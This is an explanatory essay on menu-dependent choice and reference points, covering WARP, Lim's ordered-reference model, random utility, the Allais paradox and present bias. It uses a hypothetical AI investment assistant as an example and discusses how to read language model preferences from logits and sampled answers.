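# Set-dependent reference points and AI preferences that change with the options offered

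## Background: consistent choice, reference points and what counts as a model's preference

A chooser has set-dependent preferences when its ranking of two options depends on what else is on offer. For example, an AI assistant investing a client's savings might have to choose between a steady fund and a riskier one with a higher expected return. If these are the only options, it picks the riskier fund. If it is also offered an account that pays a guaranteed sum, it picks the steadier fund, even though neither fund has changed.

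The two choices could simply be inconsistent, since an account the assistant turns down should not change which fund is better. But they could also follow a coherent pattern. A guaranteed payment may make the assistant less willing to bear risk, so that it would favour steadier funds on every list that includes the account. Lim's *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* develops a theory of this kind, in which the list of options determines a reference point and the standard models of choice hold as long as that point stays the same. The assistant's principal, the client on whose behalf it chooses, would want to correct an inconsistency but might want to keep a coherent pattern.

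### Consistent choice

A menu is the set of options offered in one choice. The usual test of consistency across menus is the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. Suppose a smaller menu B is drawn from a larger menu A. If any options chosen from A are still available in B, WARP requires the chooser to pick exactly those from B. In symbols, write c(A) for the set of options chosen from A, which may contain more than one option because of ties. Whenever B ⊂ A and c(A) ∩ B is not empty, c(B) = c(A) ∩ B. For example, a diner who orders fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should still order fish when the pasta runs out. A pair of choices that violates WARP is called a reversal. The assistant above commits one, because it chooses the steadier fund from three options but not from two.

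Utility maximisation means assigning a number to every option and choosing the available option with the highest number. The diner's numbers might be 3 for fish, 2 for steak and 1 for pasta. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) starts from Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen's result that choices satisfy WARP if and only if a single complete and transitive ranking explains them all. A complete ranking compares every pair of options. A ranking is transitive if, whenever fish beats steak and steak beats pasta, fish also beats pasta. With finitely many options, every complete and transitive ranking has a matching utility function. A reversal therefore rules out every utility function.

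The result assumes that we have observed choices from enough menus. Two different pairs are never subsets of each other, so pairwise choices alone cannot violate WARP as stated here. Suppose a diner chooses fish over steak, steak over pasta, and pasta over fish. These choices form a cycle, but they violate WARP only once the diner also chooses from all three dishes, because whichever dish the diner picks was rejected in one of the pairs. An experimenter who shows a language model only pairs will therefore never see a menu effect.

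WARP applies to any kind of option. Two further conditions apply to particular kinds, and economists usually treat them as separate assumptions.

Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leave their ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers a free train ticket to a coin toss for a free flight should also prefer a one-in-ten chance of the train ticket to a one-in-ten chance of that coin toss. Both mixtures give nothing nine times out of ten, and in the remaining case the original comparison applies. Independence, WARP and a continuity condition together imply expected utility, which scores a gamble by adding up the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

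Stationarity requires that delaying two payments by the same amount of time leave their ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers £110 in a week to £100 today should therefore prefer £110 in 53 weeks to £100 in 52. Exponential discounting has this property. It values a payment x at time t at δ^t·u(x), where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A further delay of d multiplies both values by δ^d, so the larger stays larger.

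People break both conditions. Many theories keep WARP but allow the single ranking to have an unusual shape. Lim's theory instead drops the single ranking and traces failures of WARP, Independence and Stationarity to the same cause.

### Where a reference point comes from

A reference point is the option or level that determines which preferences a chooser applies. *Reference Point Effects* (Dean, 2022) describes the standard experiment, in which the researcher keeps the available options the same, changes the reference point and checks whether choices change. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler did this by giving mugs to 22 of 44 people and opening a market. If owning a mug didn't affect how much people valued it, about 11 mugs should have changed hands. In four sessions, people traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The median owner valued the mug at $5.25 and the median non-owner at $2.75.

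Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler dispute the mug result, arguing that the gap disappears once subjects have practised and understand the procedure. Another experiment in Dean's lecture does not involve owning an object. One group received 3,500 agoras (Israeli cents) and chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining 1,500 or losing 500. A second group received nothing initially and chose between 4,000 for certain and an even chance of 5,000 or 3,000. Both groups faced the same possible final amounts, but 38% of the first group took the gamble, compared with 54% of the second.

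In both experiments the reference point comes from outside the menu. The same is true in prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, typically the status quo, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. To predict a choice, an analyst needs to know the menu and what the person already has. A prompt that mentions a client's current holdings could give a language model the same kind of reference point.

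Other theories derive the reference point from the choice itself. Dean (2022), in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, gives the example of a job that will pay either $50,000 or $100,000. The lower salary may feel like a loss even to someone who has never earned more, because expectations set the standard. But those expectations depend on whether the person takes the job, which in turn depends on the expectations. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin dealt with this circularity by looking for options that a person would choose if they already expected to choose them. The reference point therefore doesn't depend on what the person already has. Lim's theory also draws the reference point from the menu, but more simply, by using a fixed ranking of all options to select it.

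An experimenter can change an outside reference point while keeping the menu the same, but can change one that the menu fixes only by adding or removing an option. As Dean notes, purely menu-based theories therefore have trouble explaining the mug results, since owners and non-owners face the same choice between a mug and money. I see no reason why both kinds of reference point could not operate together in one system.

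Testing whether the menu sets a language model's reference point therefore requires holding the rest of the prompt constant, including any mention of current holdings, defaults or expected results.

### What one can observe in a language model

Here, a model's preference means a pattern in its choices and does not imply that the model wants anything. Three kinds of data can reveal the pattern: a single stated choice, the frequency of each choice over repeated samples, and the scores behind the answer.

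Before a language model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) force the model to answer a choice between investments with one token, the letter of an option. They read the logits directly in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. For closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they sample the answer repeatedly and count how often the model gives each letter.

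For options A and B with logits u(A) and u(B), softmax gives the odds

P(A)/P(B) = exp[(u(A) − u(B))/τ],

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose the gap between the logits is 0.2. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 55% of the time and B about 45%, so two samples from the very same prompt disagree almost half the time. One answer from each of two menus is weak evidence of a reversal. At temperature 0.2 the same gap gives A about 73% of the time, and close to zero the model answers A nearly always, so that a tiny difference looks like a firm preference.

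Logits avoid this problem, since temperature is applied only after the model has computed them. However, a logit is a score for the letter "A" rather than for the fund it labels, so a model that favours the first letter will show a gap even between two copies of the same fund. One-token answers also give the model no chance to deliberate, and Buchanan and Foster liken them to fast, intuitive judgement in people. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the logits for the final letter depend on the reasoning it happened to produce, so frequencies over complete runs are the better record.

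### Consistency when choices are random

WARP applies to definite choices, so choice frequencies need other conditions. The best known is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, trace it to a rule of the psychologist Duncan Luce. Under this rule, each option has a positive strength, and its probability of being chosen is that strength divided by the total strength of all options on the menu. Options with strengths 2 and 1 have odds of two to one. Adding a third option of strength 1 makes the probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%, but the odds between the original two are still two to one.

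Softmax has the same form as Luce's rule, so language models automatically satisfy IIA, but only within a single prompt. Adding an option changes the prompt, so the model recomputes all its logits, and the gap between the logits of the original two options may change. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

A random utility model is a more permissive standard. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, define it as a probability distribution over strict rankings of all the options. The distribution is the same for every menu, and how often an option is chosen from a menu equals the total probability of the rankings that put it above everything else there. Random utility models can violate IIA. Buchanan and Foster describe IIA as an implication of random utility, but it follows only in the special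 case they use, the logit model, which adds an independent random term with a particular distribution to each option's utility.

In the standard illustration, a traveller can go by car or by red bus, and chooses each half the time. The operator then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* explains that the logit formula makes the ratio between the probabilities of any two options independent of the other options. The car and the red bus must therefore stay equally likely, and since the blue bus must match the red one, each option gets a third. EPFL's *Nested logit models* uses a model that groups the buses together and derives a more sensible prediction of one half for the car and one quarter for each bus.

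The odds of car against red bus have risen from 1:1 to 2:1, so IIA fails, although no preference has changed. Half of the traveller's rankings put the car first, a quarter put the red bus first and the blue bus second, and a quarter put the blue bus first and the red bus second. This distribution of rankings explains the choices both before and after the blue bus became available. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), credits the economist Gérard Debreu with first raising the problem, in a 1960 comment on Luce's theory.

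Even the most frequent choice can switch this way. The traveller might at first choose the red bus 55% of the time and the car 45%. If the blue bus then takes half of the red bus's share, the red bus falls to 27.5% and the car, still at 45%, becomes the most frequent choice. Someone who recorded only the most common answer on each menu would report a reversal.

Stable rankings can explain only some changes in choice, however. Any ranking that puts an option first on a large menu also puts it first on every smaller menu that contains it. Adding an option can therefore never raise the frequency of an existing one, and the existing options together lose exactly the share that the new one gains. Suppose the assistant picks the riskier fund 70% of the time and the steadier fund 30%, and the guaranteed account is then added. If the assistant takes the account 5% of the time, neither fund's share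 can rise, and neither can fall by more than five points. If it never takes the account, the shares must stay at 70% and 30%. No random utility model could explain a rise in the steadier fund's share to 60%.

Pooling data can also mislead, even without sampling error. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) separates two sources of randomness: different choosers may have different preferences, and a single chooser may vary between occasions. Answers collected under several prompt wordings or personas can contain both. In an example from *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), one person chooses x over y 20% of the time and another does so 70% of the time. When a third option is added, they choose x 30% and 80% of the time. Each person's favourite stays the same, y for the first and x for the second. But the average frequency of x rises from 45% to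 55%, so the favourite in the pooled data changes from y to x. Each person does choose x more often from the larger menu, which no random utility model allows, but the change of favourite appears only in the average.

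## How a menu can fix the reference point: the ordered-reference model

If preferences could differ with every menu, a theory of choice would explain any set of choices, including those of an assistant that picks funds at random. Lim avoids this by letting the menu affect preferences only through one of its options, the reference point.

### How the model produces a choice

The ordered-reference model has two parts. One is a reference order, a fixed ranking without ties of every option that could appear on a menu. The other is a collection of utility functions, one attached to each option. Faced with a menu A, the chooser finds the option on A that stands highest in the reference order, takes the utility function attached to that option, and picks whatever on A has the highest utility. In symbols,

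c(A) = argmax over y in A of u_r(A)(y),

where r(A) is the option on A that stands highest in the reference order, u_r(A) is the utility function attached to it, and "argmax" means the option or options with the highest value.

Suppose the investment assistant's reference order puts the guaranteed account first, the riskier fund second and the steadier fund third. When all three are on the menu, the account is the reference point. The utility function for that reference point might give the steadier fund 3, the riskier fund 2 and the account 1, so the assistant buys the steadier fund. Without the account, the riskier fund becomes the reference point. The utility function for this reference point might give the riskier fund 2 and the steadier fund 1, so the assistant buys the riskier fund.

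An option can rank high in the reference order without being attractive. Here the account ranks first in that order but has the lowest utility, so the assistant never chooses it. In other cases, the reference point may also be the best option available.

The basis for the order depends on the setting. For options in general, Lim suggests salience, so the chooser's preferences depend on which option draws its attention. Shoppers, for example, might judge products against the top search result or one they have seen advertised. The order has a more definite meaning for gambles and dated payments, where the reference point is the safest gamble or the earliest payment.

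### The axiom behind the model

An observer sees choices, not reference orders or utility functions, so the model needs a condition that choices alone can satisfy or violate. Lim's condition is the Reference Dependence axiom:

*Every menu A contains at least one option x such that WARP holds across all the sub-menus of A that keep x.*

The sub-menus include A itself. If only changes of reference point cause reversals, keeping the reference point on the menu should prevent them. Ordinary WARP is stricter because it requires consistency across all menus. A chooser who satisfies WARP therefore also satisfies the axiom, with any option serving as x.

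Lim proves that choices satisfy Reference Dependence and a continuity condition if and only if some reference order and some set of utility functions generate them through the formula above. Continuity means, roughly, that if a sequence of menus gets closer and closer to a limit menu, an option chosen from every menu in the sequence is also chosen from the limit menu. This condition always holds when there are finitely many options.

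To see why the model implies the axiom, let x be the reference point of A. Since x outranks everything else on A, it is also the reference point of every sub-menu that contains it. The chooser therefore applies the same utility function to all those sub-menus, and choices that maximise a single function satisfy WARP.

In the other direction, we build the reference order from the choices. With finitely many options, we start from the menu that contains all of them. By the axiom, this menu has an option x such that choices satisfy WARP across all menus containing x, and we put x at the top of the order. We then apply the axiom to the menu of everything except x to find the second option, and continue until no options are left. This sorts the menus into groups that share a highest-ranked option, and WARP holds within each group.

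The utility functions can be built from the same data. If the chooser picks y from {x, y, z} when x is the reference point, then u_x must rank y above z. If it picks x, then u_x ranks both y and z below x, and their order can never affect a choice while x is available. Lim's own proof uses more advanced mathematics because it also covers infinite sets, such as all the gambles over a set of prizes.

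### A worked example with four options

Lim illustrates the axiom with four options, a, b, c and d, and one choice from each of the 11 menus that contain at least two of them. The table below follows Lim's example, except that the chooser picks c from {b, c, d}, where Lim's latest version has b. This change produces more reversals, which makes the reference points easier to see.

| Menus with a | Choice | Menus with d but not a | Choice | Remaining menu | Choice |
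|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | b | {b, c, d} | c | {b, c} | b |
| {a, b, c} | b | {b, d} | b | | |
| {a, b, d} | b | {c, d} | c | | |
| {a, c, d} | d | | | | |
| {a, b} | b | | | | |
| {a, c} | a | | | | |
| {a, d} | d | | | | |

These choices contain three reversals:

- The chooser picks b from {a, b, c, d} but c from {b, c, d}.
- It picks d from {a, c, d} but c from {c, d}.
- It picks c from {b, c, d} but b from {b, c}.

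Only a can be the reference point of the full menu, because b, c and d all appear in both {a, b, c, d} and {b, c, d}, and the choices from those two menus conflict. The seven menus that contain a are consistent with each other, and the ranking b, d, a, c (from best to worst) explains every choice in the first column.

Among the menus without a, the choices from {b, c, d} and {b, c} conflict. Both menus contain b and c, so the reference point of {b, c, d} must be d. The ranking c, b, d explains all three choices in the middle column. From the remaining menu, {b, c}, the chooser picks b. Either b or c can be the reference point there, since the attached utility function only has to rank b above c.

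So the reference order begins with a and then d. The chooser ranks b above c when a is on the menu, c above b when d is on the menu but a is not, and b above c again when neither is. These shifts look erratic to anyone who doesn't know the reference order.

In Lim's version, where the chooser picks b from {b, c, d}, the only remaining reversal is between {a, c, d} and {c, d}. So a must still rank above c and d in the reference order, but b can take any position. Lim uses a and then d as reference points, which works, but b could also come first, because the chooser picks b from every menu that contains it. Of the 24 possible reference orders, eight fit Lim's choices and two fit those in the table.

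### Identifying the reference by removing an option

Suppose a chooser picks y from a menu and we then remove some other option, x. If x was not the reference point, the reference point is still on the menu and still ranks highest, so the same utility function applies. Option y still has the highest utility, so the choice cannot change. If the choice does change, x must have been the reference point, which means x outranks everything else on the original menu.

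The assistant's single reversal is enough to show that the guaranteed account ranks above both funds in its reference order. The reversal also lets us predict choices from menus nobody has tried yet. If the assistant is offered only the steadier fund and the account, it must choose the steadier fund, because the account is still the reference point and the assistant has already chosen the steadier fund over it in that case. The assistant may choose either option from a menu of the riskier fund and the account, because its choices so far don't show how those two compare.

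Suppose next that the menu contains a bond as well as the two funds and the account. If the account ranks above the bond in the reference order, the model rules out choosing the riskier fund. If the assistant chooses that fund anyway, the model can fit the choice only by ranking the bond above the account, which restricts what the assistant can choose from every other menu containing the bond.

Removing two options at once is less informative, since a reversal then shows only that the reference point was one of the two. The absence of a reversal proves little, because the removed option may have been the reference point and the utility function for the new reference point may lead to the same choice. If a chooser never commits a reversal on any menu, its choices give no evidence that its preferences depend on a reference point, as Lim notes, because a single ranking explains them equally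 well.

### What the model rules out

In the ordered-reference model, menus share utility functions. With n options, there are at most n functions for about 2^n menus, so ten options give at most ten functions for 1,023 menus. If every menu had its own function, we could fit any choice by giving the chosen option a utility of 1 and the others 0, but we would learn nothing about choices from other menus.

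This sharing makes it possible to refute the model with three choices. Suppose a chooser picks

- b from {a, b, c},
- a from {a, b}, and
- c from {b, c}.

Removing c changes the choice from b to a, so c must be the reference point of the full menu. But removing a changes the choice from b to c, so a must also be the reference point. Since a menu has only one reference point, no reference order fits these choices.

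Lim makes the same point in a footnote but lists {a, c}, with a chosen, in place of {b, c}. The choices as printed do not refute the model. Since b is not on {a, c}, choosing a there cannot conflict with choosing b from the full menu, and c can serve as the reference point with the ranking b, a, c. The rest of the footnote uses {b, c}, the menu required for the argument.

More generally, the axiom fails on a menu A if the choice from A forms a reversal with the choice from each of two sub-menus that together make up A. Every option on A is in at least one of those sub-menus, so keeping that option available does not prevent a reversal. In the example, {a, b} and {b, c} together make up {a, b, c}.

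Choices among only three options are weak evidence for the ordered-reference model, even if the choices are perfectly reliable. With three options and no ties, there are three possible choices from the full menu and two from each pair, which makes 24 patterns. The model allows the six that satisfy WARP and another 12 that contain one reversal. It excludes the remaining six, in which the option chosen from the full menu is rejected in both of its pairs. A chooser that picked at random from every menu would therefore fit the model three times out of four. With four options there are 20,736 patterns, of which 960 fit the model, including the 24 that satisfy WARP, so a random chooser would fit it less than one time in twenty.

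The model can explain some behaviour that looks incoherent, such as that of the diner who chooses fish over steak, steak over pasta, and pasta over fish. No single ranking can explain this cycle. Suppose the diner also picks fish when all three are available. Removing the steak then switches the choice from fish to pasta, so steak is the reference point when it is on the menu. Two rankings then explain the cycle. The diner ranks fish first, steak second and pasta third when steak is on the menu, and ranks pasta above fish when it isn't.

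### Conspicuity as the source of the order

Two different menus can also give conflicting evidence about the reference order. If removing x from a menu that contains y causes a reversal, x outranks y. If removing y from another menu that contains x also causes a reversal, y outranks x, and the model fails even if neither menu refutes it alone.

Kıbrıs, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2018), in *A Theory of Reference Point Formation*, turn this observation into an axiom called Single Reversal. If removing x causes a reversal in a menu containing y, then removing y must never cause one in a menu containing x. They prove that, for a finite set of options and a single choice from each menu, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they fit the ordered-reference model. They also show that such reversals are the only evidence about the order. If removing x never causes a reversal in a menu containing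 y, at least one order that fits the choices puts y above x.

They call the reference order a conspicuity ranking because it reflects how noticeable each option is. Someone buying a plane ticket may sort the list by price and judge every other ticket against the cheapest. Conspicuity can also come from features that don't affect value, such as the size or colour of a package, and it can differ from person to person. An outsider usually cannot observe the ranking and has to infer it from reversals.

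Conspicuity can explain how a decoy, an added option that is rarely chosen and usually inferior to another on the menu, may shift choice among the rest. Kıbrıs and colleagues combine their conspicuity ranking with a standard model of loss aversion, in which a loss from the reference point counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. The ranking allows the loss-aversion model to account for decoys, which critics had said it could not do.

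For example, suppose a buyer scores laptops on battery life and speed. The fast laptop scores 10 for battery and 20 for speed, and the long-life laptop scores 20 and 11. If the fast laptop is more conspicuous, it is the reference point and has a value of 0. The long-life laptop gains 10 on battery and loses 9 on speed. Losses count double, so its value is 10 − 18 = −8, and the buyer takes the fast laptop. If the menu also includes a still more conspicuous decoy that scores 18 and 10, slightly worse than the long-life laptop on both, the decoy becomes the reference point. The long-life laptop is then worth 2 + 1 = 3 and the fast one −16 + 10 = −6, so the buyer switches to the long-life laptop. A decoy slightly worse than the fast laptop, at 9 and 18, would have left the choice unchanged.

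This explanation depends heavily on loss aversion. The general model does not restrict how one utility function relates to another, so it would fit just as well if each decoy had helped the laptop it did not resemble. Lim acknowledges that this lack of structure is a weakness of the model for options in general. The versions for gambles and payments avoid it by specifying the direction in which preferences change.

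Kıbrıs and colleagues also study a special case in which the chooser has one utility function throughout, and the reference point only rules out some options. Suppose the investment assistant chooses the steadier fund from all three options, but the riskier fund when the account is missing. Offered the account and only one of the funds, it chooses the fund. In the general model, removing the account changes how the assistant ranks the funds. In the special case, the assistant always ranks the steadier fund higher, but when the account is missing, the riskier fund becomes the reference point and rules out the steadier one. Both explanations fit all four choices, so the client cannot tell from these choices alone whether the assistant's preferences changed or it only stopped considering the steadier fund.

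### What Lim adds to earlier work

Lim presents the model for options in general as equivalent to the "triggered rationality" of Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *Two Comments on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, and to the conspicuity model that Kıbrıs and colleagues published in *Economic Theory* in 2023. Kıbrıs, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2024), in *A Random Reference Model*, let the reference point vary at random to model choosers whose answers vary from one occasion to the next. Lim's paper grew out of a 2020 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University. Lim first posted it in May 2021 and last revised it in February 2024, and it remains a working paper.

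Lim's main addition is the Reference Dependence axiom, which requires an option whose presence guarantees consistent choices. Consistency here can include conditions beyond WARP. For gambles, choices must satisfy both WARP and Independence as long as the reference point stays on the menu. For dated payments, they must satisfy WARP and Stationarity.

Single Reversal does not extend in this way, even if a violation of Independence also counts as a reversal. Lim's counterexample uses two gambles, p and q, and two others, p′ and q′, formed by mixing p and q with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The chooser picks p from all four, q from {p, q}, and q′ from {p′, q′}. Choosing p from all four and q from {p, q} violates WARP, which rules out p and q as reference points. Choosing p from all four and q′ from {p′, q′} violates Independence, because a chooser who prefers p to q should prefer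 p′ to q′, and this rules out p′ and q′. No possible reference point remains, yet Lim shows that choices from the other menus can be specified so that Single Reversal still holds.

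## How fixed-reference coherence produces odd risk and time preferences

The general ordered-reference model does not specify how a new reference point changes preferences. Lim's versions for gambles and dated payments specify the direction of the change, which lets them account for two oddities of human choice, the Allais paradox and present bias. Both oddities appear only when we compare menus with different reference points.

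### The safest option as the reference point

An expected-utility chooser is risk averse when its utility function is concave, which means each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose u(0) = 0 and u(4000) = 1. A straight line between them gives u(3000) = 0.75. If u(3000) is instead 0.84, the chooser finds $3,000 for certain as good as an 84% chance of $4,000, which pays $3,360 on average. It would therefore give up $360 on average to avoid the risk.

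In Lim's version for risk, the reference point is the safest gamble on the menu, and a safer reference point makes the utility function more concave. If gamble q ranks above gamble p in the reference order, then u_q = f(u_p) for some concave function f. The two functions may be identical, so ordinary expected utility is a special case. The psychological idea is that people accept risk more easily when they can't avoid it.

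Lim uses two criteria to define "safest". Under the first, a gamble is riskier than another if it has the same average payout but a wider spread. This doesn't cover gambles with different averages, so Lim adds a second criterion. A gamble is also riskier if it makes both the best and the worst possible prizes more likely and reduces the probability of every prize in between by the same proportion. For example, an 80% chance of $4,000 averages $3,200, so the first criterion doesn't apply when comparing it with a sure $3,000. If prizes range from nothing to $4,000, the gamble is riskier under the second criterion because it moves all the probability from $3,000 to the best and worst prizes.

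Many pairs, such as two guaranteed sums, remain unranked, so their ranking depends on the chooser's own reference order. In a 2019 draft, Lim suggests that the larger sum might rank higher, in which case adding a sure $7 to a menu that already has a sure $5 would make the chooser more cautious. This would fit a finance pattern called reaching for yield, in which investors put less into risky assets when the risk-free rate is higher. Similarly, the client might find the assistant favouring steadier funds after the rate on the guaranteed account rises.

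The first of the two main axioms is Reference Dependence, applied to both WARP and Independence, and it also requires the option kept on the menu to be a least risky gamble. The second is that adding options must never make the chooser more willing to take risks. The remaining conditions are continuity and a rule against choosing a gamble when the menu has another that is at least as likely to reach every prize level and more likely to reach some.

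The model would be hard to fit to data if every possible gamble had its own function. Lim suggests that an analyst could restrict the functions to a standard family in which a single number measures risk aversion. The analyst then needs only one number for each reference point, and that number can never fall as the reference point gets safer.

### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published his paradox in 1953. In the version known as the common-ratio effect, people tend to prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives the second pair. This is the same as mixing each original option with a 75% chance of getting nothing, so Independence requires the ranking to stay the same.

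The sure $3,000 beats the 80% chance of $4,000 if u(3000) is above 0.8. The 25% chance of $3,000 beats the 20% chance of $4,000 if 0.25 × u(3000) is above 0.2, which again means u(3000) is above 0.8. So no single value of u(3000) can produce both of the usual choices.

In the model, the utility of $3,000 depends on the menu. When the sure $3,000 is on the menu, it is the reference point, and u(3000) might be 0.84. When the menu has only the two gambles, the safest option is the 25% chance of $3,000. The utility function is then less concave, and u(3000) might be 0.78. That makes the 25% chance worth 0.195, slightly less than the 0.2 for a 20% chance of $4,000.

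The reverse pattern is to choose an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000, but a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000. Lim's model rules this out as long as the sure $3,000 ranks above the 25% chance of $3,000 in the reference order, because the chooser would have to be more risk averse when the sure $3,000 is unavailable. Expected utility therefore allows two of the four possible pairs of choices, and Lim's model allows three.

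The usual Allais choices are still weak evidence for a changing reference point, because other theories explain them with a single ranking of gambles. Rank-dependent utility, for example, does so by weighting probabilities unevenly. Telling such theories apart from Lim's requires a larger menu.

### A reversal with three gambles

Keep the same two utility functions and consider these options:

| Option | Average payout | Utility without the sure $3,000 | Utility with the sure $3,000 |
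|---|---|---|---|
| q1: 45% chance of $4,000, 50% chance of $3,000, 5% chance of nothing | $3,300 | 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.84 | 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.87 |
| q2: 85% chance of $4,000, 15% chance of nothing | $3,400 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 | not on the menu | 0.84 |

The chooser takes q2 when only q1 and q2 are available, but takes q1 when the sure $3,000 is added. This violates WARP, because adding an option it doesn't choose changes its choice between the other two.

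This is the Allais paradox in another form. Both q1 and q2 give a one-half chance of the same gamble, which has a 90% chance of paying $4,000 and a 10% chance of paying nothing. Otherwise, q1 gives a sure $3,000 and q2 gives an 80% chance of $4,000. The choice therefore depends on whether u(3000) is above 0.8, as in the Allais choices.

The reversal shows only if the added option is unattractive enough that the chooser doesn't pick it. Since q1 is worth 0.45 + 0.5 × u(3000), it beats the sure $3,000 only if u(3000) is below 0.9. A more risk-averse chooser would take the $3,000, which would satisfy WARP but would not reveal how it now ranked q1 against q2. An experimenter who adds a generous guaranteed sum could therefore miss a change in risk aversion.

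Testing only pairs of options would not reveal it either. With these numbers, the chooser takes q2 over q1, q1 over the sure sum, and q2 over the sure sum, which fits a single ranking.

Lim illustrates the same kind of reversal with different gambles. q1 gives a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 70% chance of $3,000, while q2 gives a 40% chance of $4,000 and a 30% chance of $3,000. The example's logic is sound, but q2 is both riskier and worse on average ($2,500 against $2,900), so the chooser prefers it only if u(3000) is below 0.5. When the sure sum is also on the menu, the chooser takes q1 only if u(3000) is below two thirds. Both thresholds are below the 0.75 that a straight-line utility function would give, so the example works only for someone who seeks risk on both menus. The chooser in the table is risk averse throughout, which is closer to what a client would expect of an investment assistant.

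### What people do when a safer option appears

Lim and Ravaioli (2021), in *Avoiding Risk in the Lab*, tested the risk model on 55 people. Every gamble paid one of two dollar amounts with equal probability. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble, sometimes with a third option that was either much safer or much riskier than both. The third option was usually a poor deal, so that most people would still choose one of the original two.

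In the pairs, participants took the safer gamble 63.4% of the time. When a very safe option was added, they took one of the two safe options 73.3% of the time. When a very risky option was added instead, they made the safe choice 60.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from the share in the pairs.

The ten-point rise overstates the change in risk attitude because it includes the 10.9% of choices that went to the new option. If that option had drawn from the original two in proportion to their shares, as IIA requires, the share of safe choices would still have risen to 67.4%. Only the remaining six points or so are evidence of a change in risk attitude. The odds of choosing the safer gamble over the riskier one rose from about 1.7 to 2.3, so IIA fails. But the safer gamble's share fell slightly, from 63.4% to 62.4%, so a random utility model could still explain the pooled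 shares. The safer gamble's share did rise in the 2 of 15 sets where most participants had initially preferred the riskier one. Lim and Ravaioli treat this as only suggestive because they made many such comparisons.

Individual reversals support the same conclusion. Adding the very safe option led to a reversal in 20% of comparisons, and 71% of those went from the riskier gamble to the safer one. Adding the very risky option led to reversals in 23% of comparisons, split evenly between the two directions, as we would expect if people were answering inconsistently. Much of the switching was therefore probably noise, and switches favoured the safer gamble only when the added option was safe.

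The lack of an effect from the risky option helps to rule out the compromise effect, a rival account in which people favour whichever option is in the middle. On that account, adding a very risky option should have made the riskier gamble more popular by putting it in the middle. *Menu-dependent risk attitudes* also varied the top prize of a high-risk, unfavourable lottery and found that this did not change how often people chose a moderate gamble over a safer alternative. Lim's model predicts this, since the safest option stays the same.

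The evidence on safe options is less uniform. Crosetto and Filippin added a safe option to three common tests of risk attitudes and found significant effects in two. When they estimated the effect on risk attitudes with a single model, it was fairly stable across the tests but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The mechanism is also uncertain, because Lim and Ravaioli could fit their data with a form of prospect theory in which the reference point is the highest payout the chooser can guarantee and losses count 1.85 times as much as gains. Their experiment therefore supports the idea that the safest option matters, but it doesn't show that people respond by using a more concave utility function.

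### The earliest payday as the reference point

For dated payments, the reference point is the earliest payment on the menu. The chooser assigns a payment of x at time t the value δ_r^t · u(x), where the discount factor δ_r depends on the date r of that earliest payment. An earlier r means a lower or equal δ_r, so adding a payment available today can make the chooser less patient about every payment on the menu.

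The utility function u stays the same on every menu. If it could change, we couldn't tell whether someone who takes $18 now over $20 later is impatient or has little interest in the extra money. We can also see the earliest payday on the menu, so we don't have to infer the reference order from reversals as we do with gambles.

Present bias is the tendency to be less patient about the near future than about the distant future. For example, someone might take $18 today over $20 tomorrow, but $20 in four days over $18 in three. Both choices involve waiting one day for an extra $2, so together they violate Stationarity. If utility is linear, so that u(x) = x, the chooser waits the extra day only when its daily discount factor is above 0.9. Suppose the factor is 0.89 when the earliest payment is today and 0.95 when it is three days away. The chooser then takes the $18 today but waits for the $20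 when both payments are later.

To turn present bias into a reversal, start with the two later payments:

- $20 in four days is worth 20 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 16.29.
- $18 in three days is worth 18 × 0.95³ ≈ 15.43.

The chooser takes the $20. Now add $10 today, which lowers the discount factor to 0.89:

- $18 in three days is worth 18 × 0.89³ ≈ 12.69.
- $20 in four days is worth 20 × 0.89⁴ ≈ 12.55.
- $10 today is worth 10.

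The chooser now takes the $18. It turns down the immediate payment but becomes impatient enough to give up $2 for a day's wait.

Lim's version of the example adds $15 today, which cannot produce the reversal if utility is linear. The $18 in three days beats $15 today only if the daily discount factor is above about 0.94, but it beats $20 in four days only if the factor is below 0.9. At 0.89 the chooser would take the $15, which does not violate WARP. The example works if the marginal utility of money falls quickly enough. With utilities of 5, 9 and 10 for $15, $18 and $20, and the same two discount factors, the chooser switches from $20 to $18 when the $15 is added.

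The model also restricts how choices can change. If we delay both payments by the same amount and keep increasing the delay, the chooser can switch from the sooner payment to the later one, but can never switch back. Adding an option can cause a reversal only if it pays out earlier than everything else on the menu. Choices from menus with the same earliest payment must also be consistent with each other. For example, if the chooser takes $18 in three days over $20 in four when $10 today is also available, they cannot take $20 in five days over $18 in four when the same $10 is available.

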